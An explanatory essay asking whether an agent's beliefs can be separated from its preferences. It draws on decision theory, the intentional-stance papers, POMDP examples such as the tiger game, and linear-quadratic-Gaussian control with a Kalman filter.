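# Can an agent's beliefs be separated from its preferences when its internals are entangled?

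## Beliefs, preferences and three meanings of "separable"

Decision theory describes an agent by its beliefs and preferences, and represents both with numbers. Probabilities measure how likely the agent thinks something is, and utilities measure how much it prefers one outcome to another. An expected-utility maximizer always picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average of utilities. This description suits a person working through a decision on paper, but it is less clear how it applies to a neural network or a tuned industrial controller, whose internal numbers nobody labelled as beliefs or preferences. Control theorists, economists and AI researchers have each asked, in their own terms, whether the two can still be separated in such a system.

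The short online post *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* describes two imaginary billionaires, April and Autumn, who show where the difficulty starts. At first both give to a malaria charity. Both think research on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) has a 0.001% chance of working, and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. By their estimates, the research is worth 100,000 lives in expectation, which is less than the charity can achieve. April later comes to think the research has a 10% chance of working. Autumn keeps her estimate of the odds, but moral arguments about the far future persuade her that success would be as good as saving 100 trillion lives.

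| | Chance that the research works | Worth of success, in lives | Expected worth, in lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, at first | 0.001% | 10 billion | 100,000 |
| April, later | 10% | 10 billion | 1 billion |
| Autumn, later | 0.001% | 100 trillion | 1 billion |

April raised her estimate of the probability by a factor of 10,000, and Autumn raised the value she places on the outcome by the same factor. The product of probability and value is the same for both women, and both now fund alignment research. Someone who sees only their donations cannot tell which of them changed her beliefs and which changed her preferences.

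### The basic terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through expected utility with an umbrella. A walker puts the probability of rain at 0.6. Staying dry but having to carry the umbrella has a utility of 5 for her, getting wet has 0, and staying dry with free hands has 10. If she takes the umbrella she gets 5 whatever the weather. If she leaves it at home she can expect 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. In general, the expected utility of an act A is

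EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of o if she does A, and U(o) is its utility.

Decisions depend on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities, not just on the order of the outcomes. If the utilities change to 4, 2 and 8, the order stays the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Adding a constant to every utility (moving the zero point) or multiplying them all by the same positive number (changing the unit) does not affect any decision.

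The walker decides once, and we need more terms to describe an agent that acts repeatedly. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives an example. A robot lives in a corridor of four squares, and its goal is the third. The other three squares look identical to the robot. Its position is a hidden state, which is a fact about the world that matters to the robot but that it cannot observe directly. A policy is a rule that chooses the robot's next action based on its history of observations and actions, for example "Go east twice, then west, and stop on reaching the goal."

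A belief state is the probability distribution over the hidden state, given everything observed so far. Suppose the robot is equally likely to start in any of the three ordinary squares, each move goes the wrong way one time in ten, and a robot that runs into the end of the corridor stays put. Its initial belief state, in order of the squares, is (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333). It then moves east and does not see the goal. To update its belief state, it calculates the probability that the move left it in each square, sets the goal's probability to zero, and rescales the rest to add up to one. That gives (0.1, 0.45, 0, 0.45). After a second move east without seeing the goal, the belief state is (0.1, 0.164, 0, 0.736). The robot most likely started in the fourth square and has been pushing against the end of the corridor, so it should turn round.

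If the robot's model of the corridor is correct, nothing else in its history would help it locate itself or earn more reward. Kaelbling and colleagues therefore use a factored design, in which an estimator updates the belief state and a separate rule turns the belief state into an action.

The last term, identification, means recovering a quantity uniquely from a given kind of data, under stated assumptions. April's donation does not identify her probability, but a bet might. For a ticket that pays $1,000 if alignment research works, April should pay up to $100 and Autumn no more than a cent. The highest price a buyer would pay identifies the buyer's probability, assuming a dollar is worth as much to the buyer whether the research succeeds or fails.

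### Three questions

The question of whether an agent's beliefs and preferences are "separable" has three possible meanings, and the answers can differ for the same system.

In one sense, an agent's beliefs and preferences are separable if some agent with a factored design could behave exactly as this one does. *Decomposing Agency: Capabilities Without Desires* (2024) gives the example of a person who wants a cup of tea and knows where the kettle is. The want and the knowledge may be in "some intertwined mess" inside that person's head, but another tea-maker could keep them cleanly apart. For some classes of problem, separation theorems prove that at least one optimal policy has a factored design. This definition needs a limit on what counts as a utility. Without one, every policy is optimal for some utility, whatever the beliefs, because a utility could award a point for doing what the policy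 dictates and nothing otherwise.

Another question, that of identification, is whether an observer can work out what an agent believes and wants from what it does. The donations of April and Autumn are one case where this fails, and an investor called Bart, from the same post, is another. Bart buys bonds and avoids stocks. Perhaps a loss would hurt him badly because the money is for his retirement, or perhaps growing up during a crash has left him too pessimistic about the odds. Professional traders use this ambiguity on purpose, often pricing financial products as if losses were more likely than they think, because it makes the mathematics easier.

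The post concludes that an observer needs some information besides behaviour. That is right for a single decision but too strong as a general rule, since other behaviour may tell the two billionaires apart. The bet is one example, and their response to new evidence is another. Suppose they see a result that is a thousand times more likely if alignment research works than if it does not. April's probability that it works rises from 10% to about 99%, and the research becomes worth nearly 10 billion lives to her. Autumn's rises from 0.001% to about 1%, and the research becomes worth nearly a trillion lives to her. If both valued a rival cause at 100 billion lives, April would now fund the rival cause, while Autumn would fund alignment research.

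A commenter on the post makes a similar point about a founder who would feel better believing in a 90% chance of $1 billion than in a 10% chance of $9 billion. Both give an expected profit of $900 million. If evidence then doubles the odds of success, the founder's honest estimate rises from 10% to about 18%, which makes the venture worth about $1.64 billion. The more comfortable estimate rises from 90% to only about 95%, and it would have to reach 164% to give the same value. A founder using the comfortable estimate would therefore accept a $1.2 billion offer for the company that a founder using the honest one would refuse. The two diverge partly because the founder rescaled one payoff but not the value of any alternative, and a more thorough rescaling is harder to detect.

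*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), a study of beliefs in language models, faces the same ambiguity. An agent whose preferences shift with the evidence about some hidden fact can act exactly like an agent that has beliefs about the fact. The researchers resolve this by convention, counting as belief whatever part of the decision-making can carry predictive information about the fact. This convention is reasonable, but the agent's behaviour does not require it.

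The last meaning is internal separation. A particular system has it if changing one internal variable alters the agent's beliefs but not its preferences, and changing another does the reverse. A system is entangled if none of its internal variables affects only beliefs or only preferences.

Existence does not imply internal separation. An agent can behave like an estimator joined to a decision rule without having a separate estimator and decision rule inside it. A game that Kaelbling and colleagues describe shows why. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. It gains 10 points if it opens the door with the reward and loses 100 if it opens the door with the tiger. It can also give up 1 point to listen, and it then hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side and the game starts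 again.

A factored agent would begin at fifty-fifty. One growl from the left takes it to 85% confidence that the tiger is there. If it opened the right-hand door at that point it would lose 6.5 points on average, so it keeps listening. A second growl from the left takes it to 97%, and opening the door now gains about 6.7 points on average. The best long-run policy is to listen until one side leads the other by two growls. But a table with five rows does just as well:

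| Row | Action | Next row if the growl is on the left | Next row if it is on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | Listen | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | Listen | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | Listen | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | Open the right-hand door | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Open the left-hand door | 1 | 1 |

An agent that keeps a marker on the current row of a table plays this game perfectly without computing probabilities or storing payoffs. The factored agent described in the previous paragraph behaves the same way, but the table does not separate beliefs from preferences internally.

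The marker works partly as a belief, since moving it from row 1 to row 4 has the same effect as convincing the agent that the tiger is on the left. But nothing in the table represents the penalty for meeting the tiger. Suppose that penalty rose from 100 points to 10,000. A 3% risk of the tiger would then mean losing about 300 points on average, so the agent should listen for longer. The factored agent could keep its estimator and would need only a new rule for acting on its output, but someone would have to write new rows for the table. Worse hearing would also require new rows. Kaelbling and colleagues found that if listening is right only 65% of the time, the agent should wait for a lead of five growls, which takes eleven rows. If a table waits for a long lead, an observer cannot tell whether its owner hears poorly or greatly fears tigers. This is April and Autumn's problem again, except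 that here the internals are in full view.

A belief state is only one thing an agent can carry from one step to the next. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) lists others, such as a window of recent observations and actions, or the current state of a small automaton like the table. Fernando Rosas, who has written on how separation theorems might explain beliefs and desires, acknowledges that there are several ways to implement an optimal policy and that some compute no beliefs.

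Large systems can have the same problem as the five-row table, even though they are unlikely to be lookup tables. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), Alex Altair considers the general question of when agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. Lookup tables are the standard counterexample, but they scale badly. A table with a separate row for every possible sequence of ten growls has 1,024 rows, and one for thirty growls has more than a billion. Alfred Harwood's *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) argues that a table with enough entries takes a longer program than one that computes the function, even with the most efficient encoding. A capable agent in a rich environment is therefore unlikely to contain a big table. This doesn't establish what the agent contains instead, and a compact program can also mix estimates with stakes, as the five rows do.

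### Where the question comes from

In a 2009 post called *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, the cryptographer Wei Dai asked why rational preferences should divide into beliefs and values, as people take for granted. The first part of the question is why human preferences have the structure this division requires. Expected utility requires that what someone prefers to happen in one possible world does not depend on what happens in the others, and preferences can fail this condition without being circular. The second part is why minds whose preferences have that structure should represent them as beliefs and values, when the same preferences can be represented in other ways. Dai raised the possibility that the division is an accident of human evolution, without claiming that this was likely.

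Commenters on the post tentatively suggested two advantages of keeping probability separate from utility. It saves work, because new evidence then requires updating only one of them. It also helps people share information, because those who start from similar assumptions can pass on their conclusions without all the evidence behind them. Other commenters doubted that animals are built this way. A dog that is touched with a hot poker right after it barks will bark less. One commenter held that the dog's values are unchanged and that it has merely learned to associate barking with pain. Another replied that the simpler mechanism is a weaker connection to whatever neuron triggers the bark, and that a weaker connection is not clearly a belief or a value.

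Dai cared about this because people tend to think that beliefs can be mistaken in a way that values cannot, and so are more willing to correct beliefs. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition, a proposal Dai cites, depends on this difference. Under it, an AI would work out what an idealized humanity wants, in part by replacing people's wrong beliefs with right ones while treating their values with much more respect. If a person's preferences can be divided into beliefs and values in several equally good ways, the AI's conclusions could depend on which division it used.

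The same hope now applies to AI systems. It would be useful to read or change a system's goals while leaving its knowledge of the world alone. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) go further and propose leaving the goals out. They work at LawZero, which is building a system meant to understand the world without preferring any outcome, and their premise is that understanding of any depth "can be disentangled from preference". They plan to train the system without any signal about whether its predictions led to good or bad results. Because they are building from scratch, they need such a system to be possible and their training to produce it. Editing the goals of an existing network requires more, because those goals have to be stored where an edit can change them without disturbing what the network knows.

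## Whether an expected-utility maximizer must have separate parts

Many decision theorists would call the five-row table for the tiger game an expected-utility maximizer, although it has no separate parts for belief and desire. Their argument has three premises. First, theorems about expected utility start only from facts about an agent's preferences. Second, the theorems derive a probability function and a utility function from those facts that together reproduce the preferences. Third, an agent counts as maximizing expected utility if its preferences can be reproduced in this way. If all three are true, any mechanism that meets the theorems' conditions qualifies, however entangled its internals are.

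### From preferences to probabilities

The best-known theorem of this kind comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (2018) lists its ingredients as states of the world, consequences, acts and a preference relation that ranks the acts. An act is a function from states to consequences. For instance, leaving the umbrella at home gives "wet" in the state where it rains and "dry with free hands" in the state where it does not. The ingredients do not include probabilities or utilities.

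Savage then requires the ranking to satisfy a set of axioms. The encyclopedia article *Savage's subjective expected utility model* sets them out, and four of them carry most of the meaning:

- The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences do not run in circles.
- If two acts give the same result whenever it stays dry, the choice between them depends only on what they give when it rains.
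- If one prize is better than another, it is better in every state that the agent takes seriously.
- Which event the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize.

The condition about rain is the one Wei Dai doubted that human preferences had to satisfy. In *The Sure-Thing Principle*, Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) call it separability and the condition about prizes state-independence. The remaining axioms are more technical. One requires that the agent can divide the states into pieces so small that changing an act's result on any single piece never reverses a strict preference.

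The condition about bets lets us infer beliefs from preferences. If the walker would rather win £10 on rain than £10 on a dry day, and would have the same preference if the prize were £1,000, the natural explanation is that she thinks rain is more likely. Dividing the states finely enough turns this ordering of events by likelihood into numerical probabilities. Savage proved that an agent who meets the axioms ranks acts by expected utility for exactly one probability function, and for a utility function that is fixed except for its zero point and unit. The probability function is unique only if we assume that a prize is worth the same in every state.

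The result is an as-if representation. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, distinguishes two meanings of the prediction that advanced AI will maximize expected utility. The system might store probabilities and utilities and calculate with them, or it might only behave as if it did. Bales works with the weaker claim because either is enough to predict what the system does. He also reads "preference" as a disposition to choose, so the theorem he uses applies to a machine without any assumption about its mental life. That theorem assumes more about beliefs than Savage's does, because the options the agent ranks already include its probabilities.

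The remaining premise is that choosing the right acts is enough to make an agent an expected-utility maximizer. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* defends this as a plain reading of the theory, which specifies which acts a rational agent chooses but not how the agent arrives at them. Most people brush their teeth out of habit, and the habit may well maximize expected utility. A musician who stopped to calculate the expected utility of every possible next note would ruin the performance. Storing every probability and utility explicitly would also be infeasible in general. An agent with opinions about 50 independent propositions faces about 1.1 quadrillion combinations, and a full list would need a probability and a utility for each. Computer scientists have ways to shrink the list, but these assume that many of the entries follow from others.

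The argument is sound as a claim about choices, but it is hard to apply because Savage's ranking covers every function from states to consequences, including many that nobody could carry out. An observer of a real system sees only a few choices and has to guess the rest of the ranking.

### Every policy maximizes something

A more serious worry is that the as-if view counts too much behavior as expected-utility maximization, because the observer also decides what counts as an outcome. Ellsberg's paradox shows how much difference this decision can make. An urn holds 300 balls, of which 100 are red and the rest are green or blue in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet £1,000 on red than on green, but on "green or blue" than on "red or blue". The first preference makes sense only if red is more likely than green, and the second only if green is more likely than red.

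*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests that people may value £1,000 won at known odds more than £1,000 won at unknown odds. The prize then counts as two different outcomes, and their choices can maximize expected utility after all. This may even be the right account of these people. But an observer who may always split outcomes this way can fit any set of choices, so saying that someone maximizes expected utility no longer rules anything out.

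McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) made this precise in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. They picture a theorist studying a robot that somebody else built. The theorist knows the robot's policy, which specifies how it would act after any sequence of sensor readings, but ignores its internals.

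The theorist then imagines an environment that receives the robot's actions and returns sensor readings. At each step the environment also emits a signal for "success" or "no success", which the robot never sees. The goal is to make success happen at least once. If no other policy has a higher chance of achieving this in the imagined environment than the robot's own, the theorist may say that the robot believes it lives there and wants what counts as success there. McGregor and colleagues call this a permissible attribution. The imagined environment need not resemble the real one.

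Every system has at least one permissible attribution, because in an environment where no policy ever succeeds, all policies do equally badly and so all are optimal. Since that attribution explains nothing, McGregor and colleagues also ask which policies are uniquely optimal in some environment. These are exactly the deterministic policies, the ones that never choose at random.

The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves this by constructing an environment for any given deterministic policy. The environment shows random sensor readings and grants success with probability 3/4 at each step, as long as the system follows the policy. After a single departure, the system can never succeed. The given policy is certain to succeed eventually, while any other policy has some chance of departing before its first success and so never succeeding. A policy that randomizes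 cannot be the only optimum, because its chance of success is an average over the policies it mixes, and at least one of those does just as well.

An observer could therefore say that the five-row table believes in tigers, or that it believes in an unseen examiner who makes success impossible after the first departure from the five rows. McGregor and colleagues doubt that attributions like the second are ever useful, but their framework gives no way to rank the permissible attributions. The result also counts against trying to detect agents by their behaviour, since being optimal for some goal does not distinguish an agent from any other deterministic machine.

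In this framework, too, goal and environment are one object. Savage's theorem returns a probability function and a utility function, whereas McGregor and colleagues return an environment that emits readings and successes together, combining the two "in a way that can't easily be separated". Suppose the imagined environment grants success 70% of the time when the robot turns left. The robot may want an apple and be 70% confident that there is one on the left, or it may be certain of finding a pear there and value a pear 70% as much as an apple. The success signal records only the product of probability and value, as the donations of April and Autumn did.

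### Updating on a failure that nobody observed

If an observer credits a robot with a belief, the observer should also be able to credit it with an updated belief after it receives a sensor reading. McGregor and colleagues proved that this is always possible for a policy that is optimal among all policies. However, the updated belief must take account of not only the robot's action and sensor reading but also the supposition that the robot has not yet succeeded. The robot has no access to that last piece of information, which may be false. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering, where "filtering" is the engineers' term for updating a belief as evidence arrives.

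Their example has two steps, and the agent gains nothing from succeeding more than once. At the first step it has a 90% chance of success. If it succeeds, it moves to place X, and if it fails, it moves to place Y, but it cannot tell which place it is in. At the second step, action A would bring success in X, while only action B would bring success in Y. An agent that assumed it was in X, the more likely place, and tried to succeed there would choose A. That would leave its chance of at least one success at 90%, whereas choosing B raises it to 100%. The best policy therefore behaves as if the agent were certain of being in Y, even though X is more likely.

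The companion paper gives a case where ordinary updating fails by a calculable margin. An environment rewards the action 0, with a 3/4 chance of success at each step, and after the first success it starts to reward the action 1 instead. A wrong action ends all further chances. The best policy is to choose 0 for ever. After one step, ordinary Bayesian updating gives a 1/4 probability that the environment still rewards 0 and a 3/4 probability that it has switched. Either policy is certain to succeed in the phase that suits it. In the other phase it has only the 3/4 chance that comes with the next step, before its wrong action takes effect. So with the ordinary belief, always choosing 0 succeeds with probability

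1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 3/4 = 13/16,

and always choosing 1 succeeds with probability

1/4 × 3/4 + 3/4 × 1 = 15/16.

An observer who updated in the ordinary way would have to conclude that the agent had stopped being rational, although it is still following the best possible plan.

McGregor and colleagues restore ordinary updating by constructing, for any imagined environment, a second one that is identical up to the first success, then gives the same sensor readings but never signals success again. Every policy has the same chance of at least one success in both environments, so the same policies are optimal. In the altered version of the example, the agent can believe with probability 90% that it is in X, as the evidence suggests, and still choose B, because nothing it does in X can count as a success any more.

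The agent's behaviour is the same under both descriptions. One gives it a simple goal and a strange belief, and the other gives it an ordinary belief and a goal with an extra clause about what has already happened. So even the rule for revising beliefs depends on how the observer writes down the goal.

Limits on memory can make consistency over time impossible. In the absent-minded driver problem, a motorway has endless identical exits, and a driver with no memory wants to leave at the second. Making the same choice at every exit fails, because the driver either leaves at the first or never leaves. The best memoryless policy is to toss a coin at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time. After passing the first exit, a driver with properly updated beliefs would turn off at the next, but the memoryless driver still tosses the coin. No sequence of beliefs updated by value-laden filtering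 fits this policy, even though it is the best one available.

### Reading beliefs off internal states

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, consider a machine whose internal state m determines its output. After each input i, the machine moves to a new state m′. An observer proposes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is a decision problem with a hidden state, noisy observations and rewards, like the robot's corridor. The observer also proposes a map ψ that assigns to each internal state a probability distribution over the hidden states h. The POMDP and the map together have to pass two tests.

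One test is that the assigned beliefs follow Bayes' rule. If κ(h′, i | h, a) is the probability, according to the proposed model, that action a in hidden state h leads to hidden state h′ and input i, then the belief assigned to the new internal state must be

ψ(h′ | m′) = Σ_h κ(h′, i | h, a) ψ(h | m) ÷ Σ_h,h″ κ(h″, i | h, a) ψ(h | m),

where a is the machine's output in state m. The other test is that this output is always the best action for the assigned belief. The model may be wrong about the world, because Biehl and Virgo ask only for consistency. The machine also never receives the rewards. They belong to the interpretation.

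Their worked example is a machine whose internal state is a single number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the hidden state is 1. The machine outputs action 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. Suppose the number is 0 and the input is 1. The machine's formula gives 15/20 − 1/2 = 0.25 as the next number. According to the model, the hidden state is now equally likely to be 1 or 2, and input 1 has probability 1/5 in state 1 and 3/5 in state 2. Bayes' rule therefore also gives 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25.

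The goal affects how the machine updates this apparent belief. The machine switches between two update formulas at 0.1188, the same threshold at which it switches actions, because the two actions affect the hidden state and the evidence differently. The threshold depends on the rewards, so changing the rewards would generally require changing the threshold in both the updating and the choice of action. A factored design would avoid this by passing the chosen action to the estimator as an input, so that the threshold appeared only once.

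The five-row table passes both tests too. Its rows correspond to confidence of 50%, 85%, 15%, 97% and 3% that the tiger is on the left, and every move between rows agrees with Bayes' rule. Access to the internals therefore supports the claim that the table has something like beliefs, and rules out the reading that its rows track the unseen examiner in this model. It reveals much less about preferences, because any penalty between about 28 and 113 points for meeting the tiger makes the same five rows the best in the long run if the other payoffs stay the same. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) accordingly treats the goal as something the observer supplies. The goal may be part of a robot designer's specification, or stand in for a biologist's hypothesis about how an organism evolved.

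### The realist reply

Realists about belief object that all of this describes choices but not what produces them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* concede that the functions in Savage's theorem need not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires, but add that those beliefs and desires may still best explain why the agent's preferences fit the theorem so well.

Edward Elliott's draft paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* asks which representations of the same preferences describe the same mind. Elliott compares six that agree on every choice. Four of them, applied to the walker and her umbrella, look like this:

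| Form of the beliefs | Rain | No rain | Score of an act | Take umbrella | Leave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability p | 0.6 | 0.4 | Sum of belief × utility | 5 | 4 |
| 9p + 1 | 6.4 | 4.6 | Sum of (belief × utility − utility) | 45 | 36 |
| 10 to the power p | 3.98 | 2.51 | Product of beliefs, each raised to the power of the utility | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Altered probability with an attitude to risk | 0.55 | 0.45 | Expected utility, with 0.45 weighted as 0.4 and 0.55 as 0.6 | 5 | 4 |

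On the as-if view, all the rows are equally good. Elliott argues that the top three describe one psychology in different notation, just as different scales can describe the same lengths. On an ordinary scale, the length of two sticks laid end to end is the sum of their lengths, but a scale on which it is the product would work equally well for the same sticks. The walker in the bottom row does have a different psychology, because she is less confident of rain than the others and an attitude to risk makes up the difference. A representation that lets the utility of a prize vary with the weather would also describe a different psychology.

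Elliott's test for sameness is partly about independence. In expected-utility theory, any probability function can be paired with any utility function. A new notation preserves this independence if one fixed rule translates the belief numbers and another translates the utilities, for every pairing. On the usual reading, the bottom row fails because recovering the original 0.6 requires both the altered probability and the attitude to risk.

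We cannot tell from the walker's choices between acts whether she is 60% confident of rain or 55% confident with an unusual attitude to risk, because she would choose the same way in either case. Asking her directly might help, as might a record of how she formed her opinion from the forecast. Elliott holds that beliefs exist independently of preferences and help to cause them, so on this view there is a fact about how confident she is.

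Elliott's realism does not require an agent to multiply probabilities by utilities and add up the results, and he suspects that human beliefs are patterns of connections between neurons. His theory treats beliefs and desires as independent in the sense that agents with every combination of them are possible. This does not require the two to be separate inside an agent, or imply that someone could change one agent's desires without changing its beliefs. A realist can therefore accept that an agent with entangled internals maximizes expected utility, provided that something in those internals plays the role of a belief in causing its choices.

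### Three stricter tests

If the as-if view is too permissive and realism needs evidence beyond choices, a further condition, such as simplicity, might separate useful attributions from empty ones. The description of a testing environment contains the whole policy being tested, so it can never be much shorter than the policy. By contrast, the description of the tiger game stays the same length when the tiger becomes harder to hear, while the best table grows from five rows to eleven. For complicated behaviour, a short pair of beliefs and utilities that predicts a long policy has real content. Bales similarly adds a separate premise that the as-if model must help to make useful predictions.

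But simplicity is also too permissive a test. A ball in a bowl settles where its energy is lowest, and "it wants to be low" describes this very briefly. Someone might likewise find a compact formula that a neural network minimizes whenever it runs. If the formula concerned only the network's weights and activations, we couldn't use it to tell which outcomes in the world the network favours. Simplicity also helps little with April and Autumn, whose beliefs and values are about equally easy to state.

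Requiring consistency over time excludes no policy with unlimited memory. The testing environment meets this condition because after each correct step it becomes the testing environment for the rest of the policy. The condition is stronger when the observer must tie beliefs to particular internal states, as Biehl and Virgo require, and when memory is short, as the absent-minded driver shows. Even in these cases, it restricts beliefs much more than goals.

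The most demanding test is to change the agent's information or goal and see whether it responds correctly. The change must be to an assumption behind the policy, such as how reliable the agent's hearing is or how bad it is to meet the tiger. New sensor readings are not enough, because a policy already covers every possible sequence of them. The five-row table fails because someone would have to write new rows for it. A factored agent passes if its decision rule can take a new penalty as an input.

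Passing the test does not prove that an agent has separate parts. A machine could hold one table for each combination of hearing and penalty, and switch tables when someone announces a change. With 20 levels of hearing and 20 penalties, it would need 400 tables, while a factored agent would need only 20 settings for its estimator, 20 for the payoffs in its decision rule, and a general method for combining them. If an agent responds correctly to every combination, the table explanation becomes less plausible as the number of combinations grows. Correct responses are still only indirect evidence. In a trained network, researchers can also test for separate parts by changing internal variables directly.

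## Linear control with noisy sensors, where the split is exact

Control engineers write down a problem and then look for the best policy, whereas an observer of a finished agent has to guess what problem it is solving. For one class of problems, engineers have proved that a controller can keep its estimates of the world separate from its goals without performing any worse. The standard example is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, which Russo (2023), in *Course Notes On Dynamic Optimization (Fall 2023)*, credits with a profound impact on control systems throughout the world.

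Consider a tank of water that should stay at a set temperature. Let x be the number of degrees by which the water is too warm. Once a minute, a controller reads a thermometer and then heats the water by u degrees, or chills it if u is negative. Draughts change the temperature by a random amount w, and the thermometer's reading y includes a random error v:

x_next = a x + b u + w

y = c x + v

The controller must minimize the expected total of q x² + r u² over the minutes it runs. The problem is linear because both equations only multiply quantities by constants and add the results. It is quadratic because the total being minimized is a weighted sum of squares, and Gaussian because the random terms follow bell curves.

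For the tank, a, b and c are all 1. The draughts have a variance (an average squared size) of W = 1, so they typically change the temperature by about a degree. The thermometer's error has a variance of V = 4, so it is typically about two degrees. The penalty is x² for being x degrees off target and 2u² for heating or chilling by u degrees. An aircraft has many more variables, such as height, speed and pitch, so the letters stand for vectors and matrices, but the method is the same.

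### Estimating the temperature

The Kalman filter, named after the engineer Rudolf Kálmán, stores an estimate x̂ of the temperature and the variance P of the estimate's error. Each minute it first predicts the effect of the last action:

x̂⁻ = a x̂ + b u

P⁻ = a² P + W

The raised minus signs mark values from before the new reading. The filter then corrects the prediction, using the difference between the actual reading and the predicted one:

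K = c P⁻ ÷ (c² P⁻ + V)

x̂ = x̂⁻ + K (y − c x̂⁻)

P = (1 − c K) P⁻

K is the filter gain. In the tank, it is the fraction of the gap between the estimate and the reading by which the estimate moves towards the reading, and it is smaller when the thermometer is noisier.

Suppose the filter starts with an estimate of 0 and a variance of 12, and the first reading is 8. The gain is 12 ÷ (12 + 4) = 0.75, so the estimate rises to 6 and the variance falls to 3. The controller chills the water by 3 degrees, so the prediction for the next minute is 3, and the draughts raise its variance to 4. The second reading is 5. With a gain of 4 ÷ (4 + 4) = 0.5, the estimate becomes 4 and the variance 2. The controller chills the water by another 2 degrees, so the next prediction is 2, with a variance of 3. The third reading is −1.5, the gain is 3/7, and the estimate falls to 0.5.

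These two numbers, x̂ and P, are the filter's whole belief state, because a bell curve has only a centre and a width.

### Choosing the action

The other half of the design, the regulator, decided how much to chill the water. To derive it, suppose that the controller could see x exactly. Let S x² be the lowest future cost of being x degrees off target, leaving out the cost of future draughts, which no action can prevent. Engineers calculate S backwards from the last minute. If S′ is its value for the following minute, the best action is u = −L x, where

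L = a b S′ ÷ (r + b² S′)

S = q + a (a − b L) S′

If the tank runs for a long time, S settles at 2. To check this, suppose that being x degrees off in the next minute has a cost of 2x². An action u then adds a cost of 2u² now and 2(x + u)² later. The sum is lowest at u = −x/2, where it equals x². Adding this minute's own x² gives 2x² again. The control gain L is therefore 0.5, so the controller should remove half of the error every minute.

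The two gains need different information:

| Information | Filter gain K | Control gain L |
|---|---|---|
| How the temperature carries over (a) | Needed | Needed |
| Strength of the heater (b) | Not needed | Needed |
| Scale of the thermometer (c) | Needed | Not needed |
| Size of the random terms (W, V) and the starting variance | Needed | Not needed |
| Costs (q, r) | Not needed | Needed |

If energy became six times as expensive, the control gain would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 and every filter gain would stay the same. If the variance of the thermometer's error rose from 4 to 36, the first filter gain would fall from 0.75 to 0.25 and the control gain would stay the same. Either kind of change could require new rows in the five-row table for the tiger game.

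### Separation and certainty equivalence

The controller cannot observe x directly, but the optimal action is still u = −L x̂, with the same L as before. This is why the controller in the example chilled the water by half of each estimate. Russo imagines someone who can solve control problems writing the controller while a statistician friend writes the estimator. Neither understands the other's work, but the combination is still optimal.

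This result combines two claims. The first, the separation theorem, is that some optimal controller consists of an estimator, designed without reference to the costs, and a rule that acts on the estimator's output. The second, certainty equivalence, is that this rule is the one that would be best if the estimate were certain to be correct.

The separation theorem can hold even when certainty equivalence fails. Suppose there is no penalty for using energy, a penalty of 9 for each degree too warm, and a penalty of 1 for each degree too cold. The controller should then aim low enough to leave only a 10% chance that the water ends up too warm. If it could see the temperature exactly, only the next draught would be uncertain, and it should aim about 1.3 degrees below the target. After the first noisy reading in the example, the next temperature has a variance of 4 instead of 1, so the controller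 should aim about 2.6 degrees below. The separation theorem still holds because the Kalman filter is the same as before, but certainty equivalence fails because the best rule now depends on how uncertain the estimate is.

In Russo's medical example, a doctor who sees noisy blood glucose readings from a cheap home monitor should not act as if they were correct, because missing diabetes is much worse than ordering an unnecessary laboratory test. Russo calls this a complete failure of the separation principle, but he uses that name for both claims together, and the doctor can still estimate first and decide afterwards.

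### Why the split works

Separation holds in the tank because the controller's actions do not affect the size of the estimation error. The next table repeats the example with the true temperatures filled in, alongside a second run with the same draughts and thermometer errors but no heating or chilling.

| Reading | True temperature, controlled | Estimate, controlled | True temperature, uncontrolled | Estimate, uncontrolled | Estimation error in both runs |
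|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |

The errors are the same across the runs even though the temperatures differ. The filter receives every action as an input, so chilling the water by 3 degrees lowers the actual temperature and the estimate by the same amount. Therefore, no action can make the temperature easier or harder to estimate.

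Certainty equivalence also needs the quadratic cost. The expected square of an uncertain quantity is the square of its mean plus its variance. After the first reading, the estimate is 6 and the next temperature has a variance of 4, so an action u leads to an expected cost of

2u² + 2(6 + u)² + 2 × 4,

plus terms that do not depend on u. The uncertainty adds 8 to the cost of every action, so it cannot change which action is best. In the long run, the tank costs 2 per minute on average with a perfect thermometer and about 3.56 with this one. The extra 1.56 is the price of estimation error, and no other control rule could reduce it.

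Neither step requires the random terms to be Gaussian (bell-curve) distributed. With linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, it is enough that they have mean zero and finite variance and are independent of each other and of the starting temperature. The regulator must then receive the conditional mean, the average of the possible temperatures weighted by their probability given the history. The Gaussian assumption lets the Kalman filter calculate that mean exactly.

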